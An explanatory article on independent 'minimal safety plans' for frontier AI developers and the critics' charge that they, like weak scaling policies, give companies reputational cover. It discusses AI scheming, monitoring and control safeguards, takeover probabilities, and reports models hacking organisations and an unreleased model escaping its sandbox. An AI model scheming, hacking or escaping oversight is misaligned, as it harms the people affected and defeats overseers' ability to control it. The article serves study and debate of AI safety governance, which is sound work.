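# Minimal safety plans as reputational cover for frontier AI developers

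## Minimal safety plans and the dispute over their use

A minimal safety plan is an independent researcher's sketch of the least that an artificial intelligence company should do to lower the risk of catastrophe when time, money and willingness to slow down are short. Researchers have published such plans since early 2025 for the few companies that build the most capable AI systems. Critics say that the plans, like low safety standards in general, give these companies reputational cover, meaning protection from criticism. They argue that a company can point to a modest list of precautions and appear to meet a respectable standard while it continues to build these systems.

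### Why researchers write plans for the least

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Training means adjusting the billions of numbers inside a model, called its weights, until the model performs well, which takes large data centres and a great deal of money. The developer then deploys the model, selling access to it and using it in its own work, and starts training a more capable one. People in the field call this cycle scaling. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without the safeguards the developer built around it, so theft comes up often below.

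The researchers in this dispute worry that people could use a model to make, say, a biological weapon, and about AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity against its will. How soon either could happen depends partly on how soon AI systems can do AI research themselves. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) expected them to do so within about two years. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, but wrote in his own name. In his median forecast, AI systems would complete eight-hour machine-learning engineering tasks in 2026 and replace a top researcher at a leading AI company in 2027. By 2028, AI companies would run between ten thousand and a million automated researchers.

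Hobbhahn pointed to the record since GPT-2, released in 2019. Progress had been faster than most people expected, and he saw no strong sign that larger models brought smaller gains. He also gave weight to the companies' own forecasts. He admitted that companies have a motive to exaggerate, but several people who had left them, and so had less motive, still argued for short timelines. He knew of no fundamental obstacle to the existing recipe of a very large training run followed by extensive fine-tuning. Hardware is the most likely weak point in this argument, and Hobbhahn cited Tamay Besiroglu, who argues that hardware limits might slow AI systems that improve themselves. Hobbhahn's conclusion holds even if the forecast is quite doubtful. He asked sceptics to give his scenario more than about a one-in-ten chance, and held that this was enough to require a plan.

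Developers take the scenario seriously too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for it. The company will treat the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automated research.

Hobbhahn's plan is minimal because he wrote it for an imagined company that tells him it fully believes it will build such a system by 2027 and will carry out his plan, but will accept a delay of no more than three months. He assumed that nobody would stop racing, that no technique for making AI safe would see a breakthrough, and that governments would sign no major treaty. He said he would have preferred a better-prepared world, but the plan covers only what to ask of a company that has already refused a longer delay.

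### Three kinds of document

The debate runs together documents that differ in who wrote them and in whether anyone promised anything.

Hobbhahn's post is an independent minimal plan. He wrote that a developer must at least protect its weights well enough to stop theft by well-resourced states. It must also make sure that the first AI system to speed up safety research substantially is not successfully scheming, meaning hiding its own aims from the people who rely on it. He compared the plan to asking whether a car could at least have brakes, with airbags and seatbelts left for later. No company signed the plan, so it does not bind any developer, even one that praises it.

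A safety framework is a developer's own published policy tying dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In it, the company commits to maintaining specific protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. These protections include automated filters that block dangerous exchanges and controls against theft of the weights. Because the commitment is public, outsiders can hold the company to it. But the company also writes the rules, amends them and largely judges its own compliance. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, describe this in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) as Anthropic grading its own homework.

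The remaining kind is a low requirement in a law or voluntary accord, which covers several companies at once and has a government behind it. Alessandro Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement on 29 September 2026. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor, and set up a board committee to receive the reports. According to passages printed in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the company's controls operate "as intended". The audit therefore measures a company against its own intentions, so a company that intends little can pass. The signatories added that it may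 make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

A developer that cited Hobbhahn's independent minimal plan on protecting model weights would be citing a stricter standard than the one Anthropic commits to in its framework. The plan calls for level four on a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research institute, by the time an AI system can replace a top researcher. Anthropic agrees that large-scale automated research would probably require roughly that level, but it lists the measure among its recommendations for the whole industry. On its own, it promises to fund ambitious security research, along with better record-keeping and monitoring.

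The people involved overlap more than the documents do. Hobbhahn considered an earlier list of measures, which Holden Karnofsky drew up in 2022, insufficient for the stakes, though he did not think Karnofsky had meant it as a full plan. Karnofsky later led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

### Marginal risk and the pause commitment

Marginal risk is the risk that one developer adds to what its rivals already impose. Total risk is the risk the world faces from all developers together. Anthropic uses "absolute risk" for the danger that remains, without any discount for rivals. It describes a "marginal risk analysis" as an argument that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose.

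A hypothetical example shows how much marginal risk can differ from total risk. Suppose that four developers sell equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and that criminals would have no chance of causing a biological catastrophe without such a model. Any three of the models give them a 10 per cent chance within a decade. The fourth raises it only to 10.5 per cent, because they already have the help they need. The total risk is then 10.5 per cent, but each developer can truthfully claim a marginal risk of half a percentage point. The four claims add up to 2 points, so 8.5 points of the total risk are not attributed to any developer. Withdrawing one model would reduce the risk by only half a point, although withdrawing all four would eliminate it.

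The gap is smaller for other kinds of risk. If each of the four developers instead had an independent 3 per cent chance of losing control of its own system, the total risk would be about 11.5 per cent. Each developer's marginal risk would be about 2.7 percentage points, so the four marginal risks would add up to nearly the total. Citing marginal risk therefore leaves out much more of the total when one company's model can substitute for another's than when each company could cause a separate accident.

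Anthropic allows itself to make this argument under certain conditions. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' capabilities and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.

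A pause commitment is a developer's promise to stop training or deployment if a model reaches a dangerous capability before the required safeguards are ready. The developer names the capability and the safeguards in advance, then tests its models as they improve. Anthropic's original commitment, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026), was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever scaling outstripped its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

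How firmly this bound the company is disputed. Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 it applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund argue that a company which kept its promise and then used such a clause would have an incentive to call its marginal risk small even when it was not. They think it was better for Anthropic to drop the promise openly, as it did in 2026. Few readers seem to have thought the promise was so conditional. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, conceded that people could easily get the impression of a company binding itself to the mast, and that Anthropic was responsible for that.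 A reader replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy in those terms more than a dozen times. That is one person's recollection, but if the escape clause was real and hardly anybody knew of it, Anthropic benefited from a reputation for a firmer commitment than it had made.

### From the first frameworks to the accord

Anthropic published its framework in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, according to Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 (2026). By March 2026, Williams and Freund counted eleven companies besides Anthropic that had done so. Legislators borrowed the idea, and California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act all oblige frontier developers to publish such frameworks. When Hobbhahn's plan appeared in January 2025, the frameworks were still spreading. He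 called them a great step in the right direction but too thin on detail.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. One of its executives explained to TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", a remark Semafor repeated in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic now promises delay only when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or when all its relevant competitors can already show strong safety measures that it has yet to match. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

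Then developers began to pause anyway. In July OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, and Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had hacked three organisations during testing. By 18 August OpenAI had halted some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed-off test environment, according to Alex Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Its leaders later said that this had hurt its competitive position, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The White House accord followed at the end of that month. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by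 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Three days before that meeting, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, as KTVU reported in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026). Nine months earlier, the company had given up the promise that might have compelled such a delay. A developer can evidently pause without having committed to do so, but it also decides how long a voluntary delay lasts, and outsiders have no prior rule for judging its decision to resume.

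### What the parties disagree about

A reputation for safety can help a developer attract recruits and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice. He says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He calls this a race to the top and says a similar effect sometimes occurs with customers and the media. Because these rewards go to whatever recruits and customers regard as responsible, it matters how demanding their standards are. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's "top" still "woefully inadequate". He considers the race towards it not worthwhile because Anthropic also draws its rivals into a faster race to build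 AI.

Whether minimal plans help lower the standard considered respectable depends partly on invocation, meaning the use of a plan by someone other than its author to support a claim or a decision. Hobbhahn listed what developers should do "at least" and hoped that their real plans were much better, but a company could still cite his list as though it were sufficient. Neither his intention nor the modesty of a plan shows whether any company has done so, and a developer that never mentions a plan can hardly use it as cover. The critics' charge therefore needs evidence of what developers have cited, and for which decisions.

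Even if developers have cited such plans, it remains open whether doing so is safety-washing, which means presenting an activity as safer or more responsible than it is. One developer might quote a plan accurately, carry out every item and admit that the remaining risk is high, while another might quote the same plan and do half of it. People who think scaling is indefensible at any of these levels of precaution will see little difference between the two, but those who wrote the plans to get the precautions adopted will see a large one.

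The last disagreement is about whether a low bar leads legislators to ask for less, and whether rivals treat it as permission to weaken their own commitments. Williams and Freund feared the second effect when Anthropic revised its policy, because many companies had modelled their frameworks on it and could now cite the revision as an excuse. This effect does not require a developer to quote an independent researcher.

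## The critics' case that low safety bars protect developers from criticism

The case against low safety bars has several steps, and most critics argue for only one or two of them. The full argument is that a frontier developer needs to look responsible because its product frightens people, including some it wants to hire. Respected outsiders publish a modest standard that the developer can easily meet, or at least appear to meet. The developer cites the standard to critics, recruits, investors and lawmakers, who then press it less hard. It keeps scaling, and a large risk of catastrophe remains.

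Critics have mostly aimed these arguments at developers' own safety frameworks and public statements. Applying them to independent minimal plans such as Hobbhahn's requires a further inference, which works better for some steps than for others.

### Why a developer would want cover

The claim that a good reputation is worth having is the easiest to support. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and said they would put safety first. According to one critic's long and admittedly one-sided history of the company, this helped them early on, as prominent people in the AI safety community urged engineers to apply and wealthy supporters of that community invested. Amodei's own remarks about why recruits choose Anthropic also support the claim.

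Another critic extends the idea to governments, start-ups and the media. On this view, people who worry about catastrophe have enough influence to make others feel obliged to mention safety, but too little to make them do much about it, so the mentions become a "fig leaf". The main example is the final statement of the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, which gave safety a single paragraph and promised further work on only one named risk, the threat to the integrity of information. The critic never finished the piece, and its evidence concerns diplomats more than developers.

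Some developers have felt little need for reputational cover. In 2024 Meta had published no safety framework, and an otherwise cynical analysis of the industry found no sign that this had hurt its AI business or caused it serious political trouble. The critics' charge therefore best fits companies that drew their early staff and money from people who fear what they are building, a description that suits Anthropic better than Meta.

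### What makes a standard cheap to meet

*Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023) makes the most detailed argument on this point, and one of the oldest. Siméon Campos posted it under the name simeon_c in October 2023, a month after Anthropic published its framework. The post compares such policies with risk management in nuclear power and other dangerous industries. There, a company first states how likely and how severe a harm it will accept. It then looks systematically for ways things could go wrong, estimates the chance of each, and adds protections until the estimates fall below its limit. It also reports the remaining risk to the people who bear it.

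Scaling policies skip the first step, because they tie protections to dangerous capabilities without stating what chance of catastrophe would be acceptable. Campos cites a passage in which Anthropic judged that a model at ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, was "unlikely" to survive on its own in the outside world or to steal its own weights. He asked whether that meant one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a thousand. If either event happened, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or had been unlucky, and a developer can always argue that it has met a standard this vague.

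Campos also described the role of ARC Evals, an organisation that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. It had written a general template for scaling policies, and each company then wrote its own version. Defenders could praise the strict policies that the template allowed while a company adopted a lax one. Critics of the lax policy were told that it was only a first version, or that a voluntary promise was better than nothing. Of these critics, Campos comes closest to the charge that minimal plans serve as reputational cover, because in his account outsiders lend credibility while the company chooses the content. He doubted that companies would tighten their policies within a few years. He knew of no industry that had done so that quickly, and aviation had needed decades of crashes. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to drop its pause commitment supports his forecast.

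Campos also objected to the template's escape clause for a developer that fears a reckless rival, a weakened form of which Anthropic had adopted. He accepted that some companies are safer than others, but argued that each considers itself the good one, so all of them could use the clause. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would say they must stay at the frontier to make AI safe, while Meta and Mistral, a French developer, would say they must keep power from concentrating in a few hands.

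Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the idea of scaling policies and sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, defended them that same month in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He argued that even a preliminary policy like Anthropic's lowers the risk, because it makes particular protections urgent and makes a pause more likely if the company cannot build them in time. Such a policy constrains a company most when a model crosses the line before the protections are ready. His defense was a good one in 2023. It is weaker now that Anthropic has removed the part that would have constrained it most, though the company still has to maintain the protections.

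Hobbhahn's plan is harder to describe as undemanding, since it requires stronger security than Anthropic has voluntarily promised. With little effort, a developer could only imitate the plan by carrying out the easy items and praising the others.

A critic writing after the security breaches of summer 2026 offers a way to tell imitation from the real thing, which is to ask how hard a company's behaviour would be to explain if it were acting in bad faith. Essays, incident reports and staff admissions that the company could do better are all easy to explain that way. Some other steps are not, and the critic estimated the chance that at least one leading developer would take each of them within a year:

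- 1 per cent for consistently supporting an American bill to pause AI development on condition of an international agreement
- 10 per cent for giving up the right to approve what outside evaluators publish
- 20 per cent for publishing an account of an incident before an outsider discovers it

These are one person's guesses, but they make it possible to refute the charge. The critic acknowledges having to concede some good faith if several developers took such steps.

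### Whom a modest standard satisfies

The critics' argument depends heavily on the claim that a modest standard reassures people who might otherwise challenge developers, which is also the claim for which they have the least evidence.

Campos reasoned that ambitious and weak scaling policies look much alike to busy lawmakers and other officials, because they differ in details that neither puts into numbers. The weak version also has the attractive message that a country need not choose between safety and progress, and he expected companies to promote it and officials to accept it. This account is plausible, but Campos did not show that any official had been misled. The closest evidence is that the British government adopted the developers' vocabulary when it asked leading companies, before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, to set out their policies on "responsible capability scaling".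 That does not show that the government asked for less as a result.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied under Campos's post that the existing policies were insufficient and that hardly anyone disputed this. He said people disagreed about how the policies would affect regulation, which Campos had covered in one short paragraph. Hubinger thought that early rules based on scaling policies would make better rules easier to pass later. Christiano took a similar view and said he would have had significant reservations if he had expected the opposite. Both men had ties to Anthropic, which is a reason to be cautious about their optimism, but they still seem right that the main disagreement is about the effect on regulation.

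The critic who wrote after the 2026 breaches attributes safety researchers' mild response to social closeness. Researchers know people at the companies and find them able and well-meaning, so they trust the companies too and respond to a worrying report with polite requests for clarification. The critic compares this to a developer trusting its own model because the model has a pleasant personality and has done little harm so far. The critic also gives Anthropic and OpenAI an even chance of preventing further breakouts during training for about a year just by improving ordinary computer security. The companies could then present a year without breakouts as progress in making AI systems trustworthy, and persuade the public to give them more time.

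Parts of the critics' case are openly speculative, including what the heads of the companies privately believe. There is also plenty of evidence that researchers still criticise developers. Williams and Freund criticised Anthropic's policy in detail, which they could do because it was public. Christiano had argued that publishing a policy would have this benefit, since it gives outsiders something definite to debate and a place to apply pressure. A company that publishes nothing gives its critics less to quote. On the evidence so far, a written standard seems to attract expert criticism at least as much as it deflects it, and any calming effect is more likely among people who never read the document.

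The charge that low safety bars protect developers from criticism applies least well to investors. Anthropic's first backers did care about safety. But by April 2023 the company was seeking money more widely, and a leaked fundraising document promised a model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day, at a cost of a billion dollars over 18 months. These newer investors hardly need to hear that the company is cautious, but they may well need to hear that its caution won't delay the product. A modest safety standard suits a company in this position because it can show the same document to worried recruits and impatient investors, while a strict standard would alarm the investors.

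### How much risk remains

The charge matters only if scaling under a low bar remains dangerous. Campos asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that a model at Anthropic's ASL-3 level would cause human extinction, given how poorly anyone could then measure what models can do. Several put it above 1 per cent, and the highest answer was 5 per cent. He compared this with the American nuclear regulator's requirement that reactor designs keep the theoretical chance of core damage below one in 10,000 a year. An extinction risk of 1 per cent a year would be 100 times that limit, for a far worse event.

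The sample was informal, and Campos chose it himself. He recognised the problem and proposed that an independent body select the experts and publish the method and most of the results. Anthropic began to treat one of its released models as ASL-3 in May 2025, and no catastrophe has followed. That does not settle the matter either, because even if the yearly risk were 5 per cent, the chance of a year and a half without a catastrophe would be about 93 per cent.

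The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition appeared in July, offers more systematic judgements. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, recruited seven outside reviewers, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford. They graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, on a scale from A+ (4.3 points) to F (zero). Four of the indicators concern existential safety, which covers a company's preparations for keeping very powerful AI under control. The reviewers used public material and a questionnaire that five of the companies returned. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

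| Company | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | C |
| Meta | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The two middle columns support the critics. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored at least a full grade higher for their frameworks than for existential safety, so the reviewers thought these companies had respectable policies but were badly prepared for the worst outcomes. The reviewers acknowledged efforts such as Anthropic's filters against dangerous requests and Google DeepMind's promises to monitor its models, but judged them "entirely inadequate". They also complained that four companies, including these three, had weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

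The grades are limited evidence. They record the opinions of seven people, some of whom have long warned about AI, and they measure preparation rather than the probability of disaster. A company that does good work in secret would get poor grades. The reviewers also finished before the developers' pauses later in 2026.

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index to create reputational pressure for higher standards, and it may do that for companies near the bottom. But Anthropic can truthfully say that independent experts ranked it first overall, without adding that they gave it a D+ for existential safety. A company can rank first by being less bad than the others, so even a ranking by demanding graders can protect it from criticism if readers look only at the order.

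### A technical plan in place of a political one

A reader commenting on Hobbhahn's plan objected, as the other critics had not, that it assumes governments will not react in time and so leaves the work to companies and the researchers who can influence them. The reader said it would be more accurate to call it a plan for short timelines in which governments stay out and safety depends mostly on technical tools.

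A plan built around government would be quite different. The reader suggested public demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, and finding and training people to explain the risks to senior officials. Trailing companies would need to know what to do if one rival pulled far ahead, such as whether to merge with it or press the government to act. Officials would need emergency procedures, ways to verify that companies were obeying a rule, and detailed proposals for a joint international project. Another reader thought any good way to resolve the tension between states over advanced AI would have to depend on governments, and wanted the plan to include a push for a treaty.

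The first reader found Hobbhahn's assumption reasonable and was not accusing him of anything, but doubted that anyone could be sure of it. American policy had changed suddenly before, as it did after the September 2001 attacks, and few people had foreseen how much interest ChatGPT would create in Washington. Hobbhahn answered that he would welcome a companion piece that treated government as the main lever.

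This exchange adds a point to the critics' argument that minimal plans are easy to meet. A company can do, or claim to do, everything on a purely technical list by itself. A developer can therefore endorse the whole list without accepting an inspector, a licence or a legal limit, and a reader who sees only that list may conclude that engineering is all the problem requires. This risk comes from how people use the plan, since Hobbhahn had stated his assumptions openly.

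The assumption has proved partly correct. There is still no treaty, but the American government did get involved to some extent, as the voluntary accord of September 2026 shows. With a plan that allowed for government involvement, something more demanding might have been ready by then.

### Whether developers would scale anyway

The strongest reply to this charge is that reputational cover makes no difference, because developers would scale up their models without it. The index gives this some support, since DeepSeek and Mistral received an F for their safety frameworks and did not answer the questionnaire, yet continue to build models. Investors and suppliers of computing power have spent enormous sums, and they push developers to scale regardless of what anyone publishes.

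Critics answer that restraint by a few people could once have made a great difference. According to the critical history of Anthropic, Amodei led the push at OpenAI to train GPT-3 at the largest possible size, partly on safety grounds, while Google's leadership declined to make a comparable bet until ChatGPT appeared. If the safety-minded researchers had refused, the race might have started years later. This may be right about 2020, but it concerns a handful of insiders at one company, and by 2026 the reviewers had nine companies to grade in the United States, China and Europe.

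The disagreement depends on how likely outside pressure is to stop developers and how much a minimal plan reduces that chance, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that continued scaling carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, that a minimal plan lowers this to 16 per cent if developers carry it out, and that stopping would remove the risk. If outside pressure has a 10 per cent chance of stopping them, the overall risk without the plan is 18 per cent. Even if the plan gave developers enough cover to eliminate that chance, the risk would be 16 per cent, so the plan would still be worth having. If pressure instead has a 40 per cent chance of success, the risk without the plan is 12 per cent, and a plan that cut the chance of stopping to 10 per cent would raise the risk to 14.4 per cent. In this second case, the plan does harm if it reduces the chance of stopping by more than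 15 percentage points.

Nobody has measured either quantity. People who think a halt is nearly impossible will find minimal plans useful even if companies exploit them, while people who think a halt is achievable will resent anything that reduces the pressure on companies. The calculation also assumes that developers carry out the plan. If a company cites a plan but does nothing, the risk of scaling stays at 20 per cent, and any loss of pressure only does harm.

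As a remedy that would suit both sides, Campos suggested that companies rename their policies "voluntary safety commitments" and open each one with a warning that they could not show it was enough and that governments should not adopt it as law. They would also publish the measures they did consider sufficient, and perhaps promise to follow those if every large rival did the same. Christiano, on the other side of the argument, also wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation and that the public should demand more than companies volunteer. Anthropic's 2026 policy goes part of the way, since it separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends to the industry. Such a warning protects people who read the original document, but a company that quotes a minimal plan can leave the warning out.

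## What the authors of minimal plans say they are for

Independent plans have mostly come with the kind of warning that Campos wanted from companies. They are presented as advice for a bad situation, and they differ in how bad a situation they assume. Hobbhahn wrote for a company that will wait three months at most. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to get useful work out of AI systems that might be hostile, wrote for a company that will spend hardly anything on the problem. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt arranged a series of plans by how much governments and companies are prepared to do. Unlike the later plans, an older proposal from ARC Evals, now called METR, would require a developer that keeps scaling because its rivals do to say openly that its scaling is no longer safe.

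### A company that will wait three months

Hobbhahn's two minimum conditions, secure weights and a first AI researcher that is not successfully scheming, follow from the scenario he describes in *What's the short timeline plan?* He imagines one project or a handful of them, almost certainly in the United States, with the government and the armed forces protecting them from theft and attack. Such a project keeps its best model off the market and uses it mostly for safety research, doing a century of human work in less than a year, then uses the results to make the next model safe. Without secure weights, nobody could be sure that the safety work applied to a stolen or escaped copy, and developers could not trust research by a scheming model.

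Hobbhahn sorted the measures into layers and wrote that a plan without the inner layer would very likely end in catastrophe. In that layer, developers keep their models reasoning in words people can read, and they monitor both the reasoning and the actions. They also prepare safeguards that would still work if a model were scheming and nobody could read its reasoning. They study how scheming arises, test their models thoroughly and tighten their security. He would have them accept up to double the cost in ordinary uses, and up to five times the cost where the stakes are high, to keep the reasoning readable. The next layer covers better training methods, longer-term research, openness about safety reasoning, and a safety culture of a kind he thought existed only in armed forces, if anywhere. He said a great plan would also have a third, fourth and fifth layer, but he left them out.

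One reader liked the plan but thought the talk of catastrophe overstated. The reader argued that if a developer kept its model's reasoning readable and monitored it, its first AI researcher would very likely not be scheming successfully, even without the other safeguards. Hobbhahn conceded the wording and said he had meant that leaving out any of these measures clearly creates more risk than he would take or humanity should take, a threshold he put well below certain catastrophe. So when he calls a measure absolutely required, he is judging how much risk is tolerable. He never gave a figure for that risk, and he listed the omission among the plan's faults. A developer that carried out every item could claim to have done what Hobbhahn asked, but not that he considers the remaining risk acceptable.

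Hobbhahn also called the post low-effort and doubted that his suggestions were anywhere near sufficient. He pointed out that a company that refuses to wait longer than three months may well refuse to make sacrifices for readable reasoning too. He hoped that a funder would offer a prize for a better plan. One reader noted that the security level he set as the minimum would not stop the most capable states if they made theft a top priority. Another asked what would happen once a developer had made its own AI safe, given that the Chinese company DeepSeek had roughly matched OpenAI's o1 model nine weeks after its release. Hobbhahn's plan barely addresses that question, because it ends with the first AI that people can trust as a researcher.

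Hobbhahn's most direct request to companies was that they publish their own plans, without the secrets, so that governments, academics and the public could criticise them. He thought every important decision-maker in a company should know the plan and how much risk its leaders are implicitly willing to run, and that employees should know if the leaders tolerate much more risk than the average employee does. The company should then tell outside experts and finally the public, because nearly everyone should be able to judge the safety of a technology that affects nearly everyone. Other critics of the companies had already asked for published plans, arguing that writing a plan forces a project to state its crucial assumptions in one place. Three months after Hobbhahn's post, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025) set out Google DeepMind's technical approach, though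 the timing alone does not show that he prompted it.

Hobbhahn doubted that any company could build the safety culture he wanted in the time available. If he had to pick one part of it, he would have the leaders agree on what evidence would make them pause development, and then look for that evidence. He expected this even of his imaginary company, which had ruled out a long delay in advance.

### Ten worried employees

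A company that accepts no delay might still employ a few people who want one. In *Ten people on the inside*, published the same month as Hobbhahn's plan, Shlegeris (2025) considers what they could do.

He described four levels of caution. At the most careful level, a developer can show that its AI systems have less than a 1 per cent chance of escaping in their first year of use, and less than 5 per cent even if they try fairly hard to defeat its safeguards. He doubted that competition would let developers hold themselves to this standard. At the second level, a reasonable developer is in such a hurry that it does things carelessly. At the third, a developer is hurried, bad at carrying out safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. At the last, a developer is at war with an enemy country or with AI systems, and would as soon let AI take over as let its enemy win.

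Shlegeris's ten employees work for the hurried and unwilling kind of company. It talks about AI risk now and then, but does not take seriously the possibility that its own systems might turn against it. The ten can collect evidence of danger, put safety measures in place, and try to produce a model trustworthy enough to take over some of the safety work. They have no power to give orders, and they keep their jobs because letting them carry on is less trouble than firing them. Anything they install must use few resources, and Shlegeris sometimes imagined them having 3 per cent of the company's computing power. It must also not slow other people down, or the company will remove it.

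Readers disputed both assumptions. The person who had persuaded Shlegeris to go as high as 3 per cent explained that ten people among about a thousand researchers would get 1 per cent, and that a few obviously sensible projects might win them somewhat more. Another reader cut the same 1 per cent to 0.3, because the company must think the safety work less useful than what its other researchers are doing, or they would already be doing it, but thought useful safety work was possible even on that. The more damaging objection was that almost no useful measure leaves everyone else's work undisturbed. The same reader thought ten carefully chosen people might manage something, but ten safety researchers picked at random probably would not. Others warned that a company could keep its departments from talking to each other, move its most important project into a small trusted group, or stop hiring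 people who worry.

Shlegeris concluded that "ten is much better than zero", and that people outside the company should make the ten more effective. Researchers elsewhere could develop safety techniques that need little money and that a reluctant company could adopt without changes. If the careless company were also the most advanced, he suggested, its more responsible competitors should perhaps prioritize safety research that the leader could use over reducing the risks from their own models.

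This plan would make poor reputational cover if a company quoted it, because the company would be identifying itself as the careless employer in the story. The ten employees could still provide cover, since a company can mention its safety team to a journalist without saying what share of the computing power the team gets. The first comment under the post asked whether the argument meant that fewer safety researchers should resign from leading companies in protest. Someone who had talked to many who had left replied that most had gone because the work was unpleasant and they expected to do better research elsewhere. That person usually advises against leaving a company with very few safety staff. If people follow this advice, the company keeps employees who reduce the risk but also make the company look better, whether they like it or not.

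### Plans sorted by political will

By October 2025, *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) had placed situations like these on a single scale of political will, which is roughly how much governments and companies are prepared to give up for safety. Misalignment means that an AI system has aims its developers did not intend. The outline below follows an AI-generated abstract of the post in an online bibliography.

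| Plan | Who is willing to act | What that makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, in close cooperation | About ten years of heavy safety work and a slow, controlled advance |
| B | The American government | One to three years of concentrated safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | Two to nine months, until its rivals catch up |
| D | A small team inside the company | Safety work with limited computing power |
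| E | Almost nobody | Efforts to increase political will |

According to the same abstract, the chance of AI takeover ranges from 7 per cent under Plan A to 75 per cent under Plan E. These figures are one researcher's judgement, taken here from a machine-generated summary, so they are more reliable as a ranking of the plans than as estimates of the risk.

Hobbhahn's company, with its three months, falls at the lower end of Plan C, and the ten employees fall under Plan D. Greenblatt recommended putting most effort into those two plans, although they are far from the safest on the list. He seems to have been asking where extra work would help most, rather than which plan would be best. Labelling plans by letter also has a practical advantage over describing each one on its own. A developer that announced it was following Plan C would be telling anyone who knew the scale that governments had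 not acted and that it was relying on a lead of a few months.

### What Shlegeris regretted

Shlegeris had earlier left out such a label and regretted it. In a 2023 talk at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, he described the plan he then favoured for making very powerful AI safe. He imagined a company called Magma that was about to build AI that would transform the world. If Magma did not use its AI, someone else's might cause a catastrophe, but if it used its AI as fully as it could, that AI might stage a coup. The plan was a compromise between these dangers. It included using AI systems to help people check the work of other AI systems, and staging situations in which a model would believe it had a real chance to do something terrible. Shlegeris compared the difficulty to that of King Lear, who learned what his flattering daughters were like only after he had given them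 his kingdom.

Shlegeris told the audience that Oliver Habryka had already complained that the talk's title made the plan sound like a consensus. He expected one or two years in which AI would go from not mattering much to changing everything, and he saw his job as helping those years go well. He treated anything that went wrong before or after them as somebody else's problem.

When he published the transcript, he added a preface expressing one major regret, that his attitude in the talk now seemed far too relaxed. He put the chance of AI takeover at something like 10 to 20 per cent if companies followed this kind of plan and deployed such powerful AI within ten years. He found it totally unacceptable for companies to decide on their own to impose that risk on the world. The benefits could be enormous, but he did not think getting them ten years earlier justified the risk. He wished he had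 opened with a warning that began "This is not the plan that humanity deserves". He thought developers in Magma's position should, in almost all cases, put much of their effort into finding an alternative to deploying their dangerous models. Following the plan made sense to him only in exceptionally dire circumstances, after society had failed badly to coordinate.

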